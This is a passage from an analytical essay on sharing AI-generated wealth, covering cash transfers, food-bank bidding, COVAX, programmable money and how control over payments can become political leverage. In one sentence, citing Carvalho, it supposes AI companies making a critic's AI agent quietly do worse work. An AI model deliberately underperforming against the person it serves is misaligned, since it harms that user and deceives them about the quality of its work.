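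Giving people access directly can still make sense if supplying it costs much less than its price. Suppose a $240 subscription costs $40 to run. A student who values it at $100 would rather have it than $40 in cash, but a farmer without a smartphone would rather have the cash. Only 37 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Computing power is useful mainly to governments, universities and companies, which could use it to build models in local languages. Dennis and colleagues point out that a supplier can adjust or withdraw access to cloud computers as needed. This flexibility benefits the supplier but creates a risk for a hospital that depends on the service. Chips that a country owns are harder to take back, but they require reliable electricity and engineers.

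Shares provide an income and, if the owner can sell them, a lump sum in an emergency. But if owners can sell freely, poor people may sell their shares cheaply, as they did with Russia's vouchers. Shares that nobody can sell are much like a cash dividend whose size varies with profits.

### Hayek's objection and the reply from AI

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could gather the knowledge it would need to allocate goods well. Much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle, which lorry is half empty or which customer would accept a substitute. The people on the spot know these facts, but the facts change before anyone can report them all.

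Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who can easily use something else do so, and leave the tin to those who can't. None of them has to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

Hayek was arguing against the planning of whole economies, and he accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum income. His argument is a weak objection to a body that pays cash, because recipients use their own knowledge to decide what to buy. It is a much stronger one when the body decides how many water pumps, doses and computer hours each district gets.

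Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planner's equations faster than a market could. The calculation is harder than he suggested, because with standard methods the work grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to plan, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012. A plan with 1,000 times as many quantities would take about 30 billion times as long. But a useful plan does not have to be perfect, and AI can find good approximate solutions. It can also forecast demand, route lorries and interview millions of people in their own languages about what they need. The purely computational part of the objection therefore looks weak today.

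More computing power would let the body divide goods faster, but it would not remove people's reasons to lie about what they need. Suppose the body has 100 solar pumps for two districts and divides them in proportion to requests. District A can use 40 and district B can use 80. If both are honest, A gets 33 and B gets 67. If A asks for 80, each gets 50, so A has ten pumps it cannot use while B is 30 short. B will probably exaggerate its request next year.

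The body could check requests against satellite images, electricity meters and stock records. AI would make these checks much cheaper, but they would involve watching recipients closely. The body could also discourage exaggeration by giving each district a budget, so that asking for more pumps means getting less of something else.

Some preferences are also missing from the data because people have not yet had to form them. A family may not know whether it prefers a better roof or a year of school fees until it has the money for one of them. An AI system could guess from what similar families bought. That works while most families still make their own purchases, but a body that replaced shopping with deliveries would gradually lose that evidence. A calculation also cannot settle whether a dialysis machine in one town matters more than a school in another, because that depends on how much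 weight the planner gives to each person's needs.

### How Feeding America replaced its queue with bidding

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, ran into these problems on a small scale. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, Prendergast (2017) describes the system he helped the charity design.

Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue, and their position depended on how much food they had already been offered per poor person in their area. The food bank at the top had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refused load lowered its position as much as an accepted one. This met the charity's goal of giving each poor person about the same weight of food. But the charity supplied only about a quarter of what food banks received and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when the warehouse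 there was already full of them.

Under the new "Choice System", each food bank gets an allowance of an internal currency called shares (unrelated to company shares). The allowance depends on need, so having rich donors does not give a food bank more buying power. Twice each weekday the food banks submit secret bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Each night the charity redistributes the spent shares according to need. Food banks can save shares, bid jointly for a truckload, or sell food they don't want, and smaller ones can borrow. Bids can be negative, so that a food bank earns shares for taking a load nobody wants.

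The prices revealed preferences that the charity had not known about. Food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, mostly because they already had plenty of produce. Those with good local donors saved their shares for cereal and pasta, or left them unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Food banks with poorer supplies received 66 per cent more of the cheaper foods and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones than under the old system.

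Supply also rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2016) puts the rise over a longer period at about 130 million pounds, on a base of 220 million. The timing suggests that the new system helped, but there was no comparison group that kept the queue.

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each food bank wanted and then simulated the old queue. Bidding was worth as much to the food banks as 32.7 per cent more food, and on average 88 per cent of them were better off than under the queue. About 36 per cent of the gain came from letting food banks show how badly they wanted a load, and another 48 per cent came from offering many loads at once instead of one after another.

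Altmann's results partly support the case for AI planning. He attributes 93 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids to changes in food banks' stocks, which a central computer connected to every warehouse could track. Prendergast thinks even a better central rule would have fallen well short of bidding, but he was judging it by the information the charity had. Live stock records would probably narrow the gap, as long as food banks had no reason to hide what they held.

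A distributing body could adapt Feeding America's bidding system to computing power by giving every country credits in proportion to population and letting them bid for hours in shared data centres. Prendergast says that bidding worked partly because new food arrived every day and the food banks expected to take part for many years, so a losing bidder could wait. Both conditions would probably hold for computing power, but waiting would be harder for a country with an urgent need. The food banks' system was still running in November 2025, when a Missouri food bank won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares and was outbid for baby formula, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

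### What large cash payments did in Kenya

Cash avoids most of this planning, provided local sellers can meet the new demand. If they can't, prices rise and people who received nothing are worse off. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues tested this in 653 villages in western Kenya (*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, 2022). The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households with thatched roofs, which it used as a sign of poverty.

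The economists randomly chose some groups of neighbouring villages in which two thirds of the villages would get the money, and in the other groups one third would. This let them measure how the effects spread between villages. At its peak, the money equalled about 17 per cent of a year's output in the villages that received it.

A year and a half after payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar paid out raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent when the payments were largest. Egger and colleagues suggest that prices rose so little because many businesses had time to spare. The average shop or workshop had fewer than two customers an hour, so a mill owner could grind more grain without hiring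 anyone.

The money also seems to have saved children's lives. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) followed up more than 100,000 births in the same area and found that the transfers reduced infant deaths by 48 per cent. Mothers worked less around the time of birth, and more of them gave birth in hospital. The effect faded quickly if the cash came more than three months before or after the birth. A single worldwide payment would therefore come at the wrong time for most births. A monthly dividend would reach every family around the time of a birth, but with much less money at that point.

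GiveDirectly is also running a basic income trial in 295 Kenyan villages. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compare four groups:

- 44 villages where every adult gets $0.75 a day for 12 years
- 80 villages where every adult got the same amount for two years
- 71 villages where every adult got about $500 at once
- 100 villages that got nothing

After about two years, people in the 12-year villages had moved from wage work on farms into running their own businesses, without working less overall. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 per cent, and their profits nearly doubled. The lump sum had similar economic effects, while the two-year payments had smaller ones, even though all three groups had by then received about the same amount. A small income that ends after two years seems a poor way to start a business. The 12-year payments also reduced depression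 more than the lump sum did.

J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that basic income payments reduced hunger during the COVID-19 pandemic but were too small to make up for lost income. Even $0.75 a day for every person in the world, including children, would cost $2.3 trillion a year, or about 1.9 per cent of world output.

Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reports similar results from an analysis of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. It found gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, including food consumption and the amount people worked. One reason for some caution about the Kenyan results is that Paul Niehaus, who worked on both the village experiment and the basic income trial, co-founded GiveDirectly. However, random assignment makes it unlikely that his involvement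 produced effects this large.

### Why a worldwide payment could turn out differently

The multiplier of 2.5 in the Kenyan village experiment excludes whatever the donors gave up, because they lived elsewhere. A global fund would have no outside donors. If it taxed owners of AI companies to pay everyone else, the owners would spend or invest less, so the worldwide multiplier would be lower.

The transfers also came to less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's output, so traders could bring in goods from the rest of the country. A global dividend would reach every district at once. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) reports that GiveDirectly is now paying up to 230,000 adults in Malawi about $700 each, which is roughly a year's output per person there. An annual dividend of $145 per person would therefore equal about a fifth of the country's output.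 Malawi could use the foreign currency to import more, but the inflow could also push up its exchange rate and make it harder for its farmers to sell abroad.

AI could keep down the prices of goods it helps to make, but it cannot make more land. In the basic income trial, landowners' estimates of their land's value rose by more than the total cash they had received. Some of that increase reflected new buildings and other improvements, and Banerjee and colleagues could not measure consumer prices precisely enough to rule out meaningful inflation. Landlords in crowded cities could still take a large part of a dividend by raising rents, a possibility that neither rural trial tested.

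### Paying people or paying their governments

Paying people directly keeps the money away from officials who might steal it, and it can change who has power at home. In the basic income trial, each adult received a separate payment, so a woman who left her partner kept hers. But the body then needs to check recipients' identities, and villagers with cash may still not manage to build a sewer or train a surgeon, because each household can benefit from such projects without contributing.

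The Global Justice Fund would pay governments for this kind of spending. Its "country dividends" would be the same amount per resident everywhere, so they would be a larger share of GDP in poor countries. The Global Justice Project estimates that they would average 8.8 per cent of GDP in Sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2 per cent in North America and Oceania over the years to 2100. Sub-Saharan Africa now spends €209 per person a year on education and €113 on health, after adjusting for price differences. At their planned peak, the payments would add €420 for education and €630 for health, tripling education spending and raising health spending more than sixfold. Matching what Europe and North America spend on both would cost 30 to 35 per cent of world GDP, far more than the fund could provide.

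An equal amount per person rewards governments for overcounting, although it looks easy to administer. At the fund's peak payment of €1,900, a government that invented a million residents would gain €1.9 billion a year. Nigeria shares federal revenue among its states partly by population, and after the 2006 census the state of Lagos rejected the official count of 9 million and published its own figure of 17.5 million.

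Governments can also respond to aid by shifting their own money to other uses. If a country receives $1 billion for health and cuts its own health budget by $1 billion, it has in effect received $1 billion for something else. Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2010 that each dollar of health aid to governments led them to cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Later researchers found that the result depended heavily on a few unusual data points, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

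### The conditions on country dividends

The Global Justice Project would attach "strong conditionalities" to the money. These would cover climate (investment in low-carbon energy, greenhouse gas emissions and an end to deforestation), spending on education and health, and the distribution of income and wealth. Governments would have considerable freedom in how they met the targets, and could, for example, run public hospitals or pay non-profit clinics. The project says members should decide democratically whether to add targets for shorter working hours and changes in diet.

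The project proposes tying most conditions to measured outcomes. This gives governments more freedom than a list of approved projects, but it requires measurements the fund can trust. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, used to pay governments $20 for every additional child they reported vaccinating. In a 2008 paper in *The Lancet*, Lim and colleagues compared these reports with household surveys. The official figures implied that 13.9 million additional children had been vaccinated, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. The Global Justice Fund would have far more money at stake, so it would need its own surveys and satellite images. To check the inequality target, it would also need to know who earns and owns what inside each country, which is some of the most sensitive information a government holds.

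The education and health targets are for spending, not for what children learn or how long people live. A ministry could meet them by overpaying for school buildings. A target for test scores would be closer to the fund's goal, but the fund would then penalize countries for droughts, wars and other things their governments did not cause.

Losing money would also hurt poor countries most, so conditions can become political leverage. If the fund withheld half a country's dividend, an average Sub-Saharan African country would lose 4.4 per cent of GDP and an average North American one 1.1 per cent.

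Conditions on individuals have a similar drawback. They do most for people who can meet them with some effort, and they take money away from those who can't, who may need it more. In an experiment in Malawi, Baird, McIntosh and Özler gave money to the families of teenage girls, some on condition that the girls attended school and some without conditions. The condition kept more girls in school. But among girls who dropped out anyway, those in the unconditional group were less likely to marry or become pregnant, because they were still being paid.

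### Programmable money

A payer could enforce much more detailed conditions with programmable money, which is digital money with rules in its software. When the recipient tries to pay, the system checks the seller, the product, the place and the date against the rules, and refuses any payment that breaks one. The payer could forbid alcohol, foreign goods, gifts to relatives, or saving beyond the end of the month. It could also change the rules after people received the money.

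Governments have already tried simple conditions on how people spend public payments. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 people 200 digital yuan each, to spend within about a week at shops in one district. The deadline was meant to make them spend quickly. Between 2016 and 2023 Australia put most of some recipients' welfare payments on a bank card that blocked alcohol, gambling and cash withdrawals. The country's auditor reported in 2018 that the government's evaluation was too poor to tell whether the card had reduced social harm. The European Central Bank has promised that its planned digital euro will not carry such restrictions, although people could still set up automatic payments.

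Rules about what a payment can be spent on often have little effect on people who have other money. Suppose a household earns $200 a month, gets another $100 that it can spend only on food, and wants to buy $120 of food. It uses the $100 for food, adds $20 from its wages, and spends the rest as it likes. If it then loses its wages and needs $60 for food and $40 for rent, the rule stops it from paying the rent. The household could buy extra rice and sell it to a neighbour, but only at a loss. So rules that seem harmless in a trial today could control nearly all of a person's spending if AI replaces most paid work.

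### COVAX and the shortage of vaccines

Money and good rules are not enough when supplies are short. In 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, set up COVAX to share COVID-19 vaccines among countries. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries, and richer countries could buy their own through COVAX. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for at least a fifth of the people in participating countries.

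In COVAX's first phase, countries would receive doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20 per cent of its people, starting with health workers. If COVAX had 6 million doses for a country of 10 million people and one of 50 million, the smaller country would get 1 million and the larger 5 million. After the first phase, countries facing a greater threat from the virus would get priority. Some ethicists objected that the first phase treated a country with hardly any cases the same as one with full hospitals. But officials needed only population figures to apply the first-phase rule, and had little to argue about.

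Rich countries reserved vaccines before the rule could apply. So and Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that by mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, 51 per cent of them for high-income countries with 14 per cent of the world's people. Some of those countries also gave money to COVAX while competing with it for supplies. COVAX was still raising funds when these governments signed their contracts, so its orders were behind theirs in the manufacturers' queues.

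COVAX then relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021 infections surged in India, and its government held back vaccine exports to protect its own population. The institute's deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. The United States also gave its own orders priority for scarce manufacturing supplies, and the European Union required companies to get permission before exporting vaccines. In May 2021 the head of UNICEF, the UN agency that handled deliveries, said COVAX was about to ship its 65 millionth dose when it should have been shipping its 170 millionth.

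In September 2021 COVAX cut its forecast for the year from 2 billion doses to about 1.4 billion. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. Many of the doses were donations from rich countries that had bought too many. Poor countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021, mostly because they were close to their expiry dates. Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that low-income countries could have prevented 45 per cent more of their deaths if each had reached the 20 per cent vaccination target by the end of 2021.

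COVAX's defenders judge it by what would have happened without it. It delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories before closing at the end of 2023, including about three quarters of the doses low-income countries received. Gavi estimates that these vaccines prevented at least 2.7 million deaths. In the 92 poorer countries, 57 per cent of people eventually had two doses, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. Seth Berkley, who led Gavi at the time, has argued that COVAX needed money before the pandemic began to order as early as rich countries did.

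Berkley is probably right about the money, and low-income countries would almost certainly have got fewer vaccines without COVAX. But earlier orders would not have stopped India from keeping doses made there. Giving people cash would not have helped either, because in early 2021 there were hardly any spare doses to buy. A distributing body that promised computing power could face the same problem in a chip shortage, since AI companies sign large supply contracts in advance and governments already restrict chip exports. It would be better placed if it owned data centres in several countries before the shortage began.

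## How control over payments becomes power over recipients

Someone who lives on payments from a single source has a strong reason to keep that source happy. Several researchers fear that sharing out AI wealth would therefore give whoever runs the payments political power over those who receive them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI takes away the income people earn from work, and with it the bargaining power they had as workers.
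2. They then live mostly on payments from one source.
3. The source can raise, cut or stop payments to particular people or groups, or because of what they do.
4. Recipients cannot switch to another source, and cannot hurt the one they have.
5. So whoever controls the source gains political power over the recipients.

A simple calculation shows how the premises work together. Suppose an official tells a recipient to stop criticising the government. The recipient will probably give in if

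q × (D − A) > c

Here D is the yearly payment, A is the income the person could find elsewhere after losing it, q is the probability that refusing leads to losing the payment, and c is the monetary value the person places on speaking freely.

Suppose a person who values free speech at $500 a year receives a payment of $10,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of losing it for speaking out. If that person could earn $8,000 by taking a job instead, speaking out costs $400 on average, and the threat fails. If AI has taken the jobs and only $1,000 is available elsewhere, speaking out costs $1,800 on average, and the threat probably works. Threatening to withhold a dividend of $145 would not silence this person even if punishment were certain, though it might silence someone much poorer.

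### Three versions of the argument

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies have reason to treat people well because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that wants more tax revenue builds schools, and a company that needs programmers gives them free meals. Once AI does the work, neither gets a return on this spending. Drago and Laine expect governments to live on taxes from AI companies, much as Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and to neglect everyone else. They also think a state that taxed AI to fund a basic income could fall behind rivals that did not.

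*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need human labour and cooperation, and that AI could shrink this need even if nobody plans to take power. If the state redistributed AI wealth, that would ease the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it, which would give the state economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that officials hand so many decisions to AI systems that no group of people is really in charge.

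*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but disastrous outcome in which a few AI companies merge with American security agencies into an "AI complex". Income tax receipts collapse as people lose their jobs. The government then has to make a deal with the AI companies to pay for its core functions, which gives the companies a say in what it finances. They could also punish critics by denying them the leading models, or by making a critic's AI agent do slightly worse work, which the critic might never be able to prove. Carvalho agrees with Drago and Laine that elites who no longer need workers would have no reason to support a basic income.

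Drago and Laine discuss states and companies, Carvalho discusses companies joined to a state, and Kulveit and colleagues' warning about redistribution concerns national governments. None of them is writing about a global distributing body. Such a body would have no police or army of its own, which makes it less frightening than a state with the same budget. But people can leave a country or vote out its government, and nobody could emigrate from a global scheme. Payments from abroad could also weaken a local ruler, because citizens would have an income he did not control.

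The versions also conflict. If the powerful refuse to pay, as Drago, Laine and Carvalho expect, a distributing body will have no money to control people with. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe arises only if voters are strong enough to win the payments but later too weak to protect them. That could happen if the payments began while most people still had jobs.

### How well the premises hold up

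The loss of income from work is still a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been rapid since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, but most working people still live on their wages.

People can also lose paid work without losing political power. According to the US Social Security Administration, about four in ten recipients aged 65 and over get at least half their income from Social Security, the public pension. They depend heavily on one payer, yet politicians fear them. Carvalho himself cites Social Security as a programme that no government could dismantle.

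Kulveit and colleagues think voting works partly because states also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. American pensioners live in a country that still needs all of that from their children. There has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone's labour mattered. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that dependent people can be powerful today, but weaker evidence that they would be in a fully automated economy.

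A family receiving $145 a person from a global fund would still rely mainly on wages, crops, relatives or its own government. Living on the fund alone becomes realistic only if the payment replaces most of what people earn now and national welfare systems shrink at the same time.

An official's power to vary payments depends on the rules. If the law promises everyone the same amount, an official who wants to punish a journalist has to break the law or find a pretext, such as a supposed duplicate in the register of recipients. Programmable money would make this kind of punishment much easier, because the payer could change the rules for one person without anyone else noticing.

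The most important premise may be that recipients cannot retaliate. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries' rulers had held power since the 1970s, and both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's sultan spent heavily on public services, and child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share wealth when they fear revolt, as Oman's sultan did.

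Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would survive advanced AI, because a government could use the technology to spot nearly every threat early and send drones against an uprising. There is already some evidence that surveillance helps governments contain unrest. Carvalho reports research by Beraja and colleagues showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduce it. A global body would have such systems only if it built them or governments lent them. But governments that have them could suppress protests against the body as easily as protests against themselves.

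### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are the closest precedent for governments funded by something other than their people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, both in and outside the Middle East. It found at least some evidence for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil does not bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

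Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. A country with weak institutions might stay authoritarian with or without oil. So they followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. In many of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy.

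Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that the result depends on the period. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, so the earliest century of data contains almost no information about oil. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference was fivefold when they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

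They also criticised Haber and Menaldo's country histories, which covered 53 resource-reliant states. Haber and Menaldo had concluded that resources had harmed democracy in at most eight of them, since most of the others had become more democratic. But countries without oil had become more democratic much faster over the same period. Without that comparison, Haber and Menaldo could have missed harm in countries that became more democratic but would have done so faster without oil.

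Andersen and Ross attribute the change after 1980 to who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies just as prices rose sharply, which suddenly gave rulers large revenues to spend. This history is a problem for supporters of a distributing body, because oil seems to have done little to block democracy while private companies kept most of the profits, but to have helped dictators survive once governments took those profits.

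Researchers still debate whether oil weakens democracy. In a later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil has a negative effect on democracy. He also addresses the concern that bad government causes reliance on oil. Companies explore less in badly governed countries, he argues, so this bias should lead studies to understate oil's effect rather than exaggerate it. But he finds mixed evidence on whether oil harms countries that are already democratic.

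Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and suggest that oil may even have helped new democracies last in some regions. Brooks and Kurtz suggest in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* that scholars may be further from agreement than they were about a decade earlier. Guyana recently discovered huge amounts of oil, but Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil had not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

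The evidence that oil money helps existing dictators is fairly good, though the Gulf monarchies may account for much of it. There is only weak evidence that oil money turns democracies into dictatorships. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* found that the effects of a discovery differ between countries, and Drago and Laine cite it as showing that countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. Norway, the best-known case, had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its fund now holds more than $300,000 per resident.

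### How far AI resembles oil

In some ways AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, and AI might replace many of them. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. This is why Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify its economy. Drago and Laine argue that a government funded by AI would lack that incentive, because AI does not run out and keeps improving.

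The comparison with oil states is too pessimistic in other ways. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was a democracy long before it had AI revenue, which makes it more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. China is not a democracy, and research on oil suggests that AI revenue would help its ruling party stay in power. Rulers of oil states also decide who gets the money, whereas a dividend that pays everyone the same amount would give the payer much less to bargain with.

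The Global Justice Fund's payments to governments are the most like oil revenue. Their peak of €1,900 per person a year is well above Andersen and Ross's $100 threshold, even after adjusting for inflation and price differences. A dictator who received this money would depend less on taxing his people. Even if he spent it on clinics and schools, as the fund would require, he could move his existing health budget to the police.

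### Distribution as a method of control

*Coercive Distribution* (Albertus, Fenner and Slater, 2018) argues that dictators often hand out benefits before anyone has forced them to, because it strengthens their control. Distribution can take resources away from rival elites, such as landowners, and make ordinary people depend on the state for a long time. This differs from the common assumption that dictators hand out benefits to buy support or calm discontent. The book draws on statistics from around the world and case histories from Latin America, Asia and the Middle East.

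In the land reform that followed the revolution of 1910–20, Mexican governments gave peasant communities about half of the country's land. Until 1992, members of these communities could farm their plots but could not legally sell or mortgage them. Banks would not lend against such land, so farmers relied on the state for credit and supplies, and the ruling party expected their votes. Plans to give everyone shares in AI companies that they cannot sell carry a similar risk. A ban on sales prevents poor people from selling too cheaply, but it also makes it harder for them to become independent of whoever manages the shares.

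In 2004 the Venezuelan government circulated throughout its bureaucracy a list of several million people who had signed a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), the economists Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez matched the list to household surveys and found that, after its release, the signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

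Under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, control over food became more important. In 2016, during severe shortages, the government began selling heavily subsidised boxes of rice, flour, oil and other food through local committees that included members of ruling-party organisations. The next year it introduced the Fatherland Card, an identity card with a scannable code, and tied bonuses and other benefits to it. Reuters reported in 2018 that about 18 million people, more than half the population, had the card. Its database, which the Chinese company ZTE helped build, could record a person's income, medical history, party membership and whether they had voted.

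During the May 2018 presidential election, party workers set up red tents near polling stations and scanned voters' cards. Maduro had suggested that voters who showed their card could receive a prize. The scan could not reveal how anyone had voted, but hungry people had good reason not to risk voting against him.

Control over food may have got people to register and turn out, but it did not win Maduro the secret ballot in the July 2024 presidential election. Tally sheets that opposition volunteers collected from more than 80 per cent of voting machines showed their candidate with about two thirds of the vote. Many of those voters were presumably still receiving food boxes. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner anyway, without publishing detailed results. The government relied on force to keep power, and security forces arrested about 2,000 people in the weeks after the vote.

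### Water tanks in Brazil and cash in Mexico

A benefit can also make people less dependent. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) studies the dry north-east of Brazil, where many poor people ask local politicians for help and give political support in return. In 2012, an election year, 21 per cent of those surveyed asked a candidate for a private benefit. A third of the requests involved health care and a quarter involved water. Politicians met about half of the requests, often favouring their supporters.

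The researchers and a Brazilian charity built cisterns for randomly chosen households, each holding up to 16,000 litres of rainwater or water delivered by truck. People with a cistern were 3 percentage points less likely to ask politicians for favours, a fall of 17 per cent. Almost all of the effect came from people who probably already had a relationship of this kind with a politician. Their requests fell by 38 per cent, and the decline continued the year after the election. Good rainfall had a similar effect.

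Bobonis and colleagues used totals from Brazil's electronic voting machines to estimate how cisterns affected votes without knowing how any individual voted. Each voter in the experiment had an assigned machine, and by chance some machines served more cistern owners than others at the same polling place. By comparing these machines' totals, the team estimated that a cistern made a person about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. They call their evidence that weaker dependence caused this "not dispositive", which seems right, because the machines record only totals. Other researchers later reproduced the results, as the team notes in *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*.

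The cistern was hard to take away because it was an asset. A mayor could stop sending a water truck but could not easily remove a concrete tank from someone's yard. A monthly payment is less secure than a cistern because the payer can stop it at any time.

From 1997, Mexico's Progresa programme paid a monthly benefit to poor mothers whose children went to school and attended health checks. A central office chose recipients by formula, bypassing the local party officials who had controlled earlier benefits. The government randomly chose which of about 500 villages would join first, so by the 2000 presidential election some villages had received money for about 21 months and others for about six.

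The political scientist Ana De La O used this difference to test whether the money won votes. In 2013 she reported that longer enrolment raised turnout by 7 per cent and the ruling party's vote share by 9 per cent. She attributed this to voters responding to a good programme, not to vote buying. In 2020 Imai, King and Velasco Rivera corrected errors in the data, used different statistical methods, and found no effect on support for the ruling party. They also found no such effect in a large experiment with a Mexican public health insurance programme.

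The later analysis looks more reliable, because it fixes problems in the data and a separate experiment produced a similar result. But neither result supports the fear that recipients become obedient, and the ruling party lost the 2000 election after 71 years in power.

### Discretion, revocability and alternatives

The cases differ in who chooses the recipients, whether officials can take the benefit back, and what else people can live on.

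| Benefit | Who chose recipients | Could officials take it back? | Alternatives | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food boxes, Venezuela | Committees with ties to the ruling party | Yes, at the next delivery | Few, during severe shortages | Pressure to register and vote |
| Favours, Brazil | Local politicians | Yes, at the next request | Few in a drought | Support in return for help |
| Cisterns, Brazil | A lottery | Hardly | Rainwater at home | Fewer requests, fewer votes for mayors |
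| Progresa, Mexico | A central formula | Yes, if families broke the rules | Wages and farming | Probably none |

Discretion seems to matter most. Officials could stop both Progresa and the food boxes, but only the food boxes passed through people who had a reason to reward loyalty. The comparison is imperfect because Mexico was becoming more democratic while Venezuela was becoming less so. But *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023), another Brazilian study, fits the same explanation. The study found that when the government audited randomly chosen municipalities, politicians there gave out less during campaigns and citizens asked for less.

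A distributing body that had to pay everyone the same amount by law would have little discretion over individuals, but it could still decide the total. In 2016, for example, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the state's oil dividend to $1,022 a person to save money, and the state's highest court later upheld the decision. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore full payments. Alaskans could punish the politicians who cut their dividend. People in other countries would need a similar way to punish the managers of a global fund, and whether they had one would depend on how the body was governed.

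The evidence on alternatives is the hardest to apply to an AI economy. Progresa families still farmed and worked for wages, so nobody has tested how a fair formula works when people have almost nothing else to live on. In the calculation above, a low q protects people even when D is large and A is close to zero, but they depend entirely on the rules staying fair.

### When the recipient is a country

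Governments can depend on a payer too. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways in which a leading AI state could use benefit sharing to coerce poorer ones. It could restrict exports of a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mostly protects its own lead. It could also share its models on good terms, wait until another country relied on them, and threaten to withdraw them unless that country changed its policies.

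Safety rules can have a similar effect even when the motives are good. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that made the world safer but also fixed in place an inequality that many of them now resent. Dennis and colleagues give the example of shared computers with built-in monitoring, which might prevent a dangerous project but would also let outsiders see and limit what a poor country did with them.

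If AI does much of a country's work, a foreign supplier could halt that work by switching the AI off, which Carvalho compares to a strike. He thinks most developing countries would have little to bargain with apart from critical minerals.

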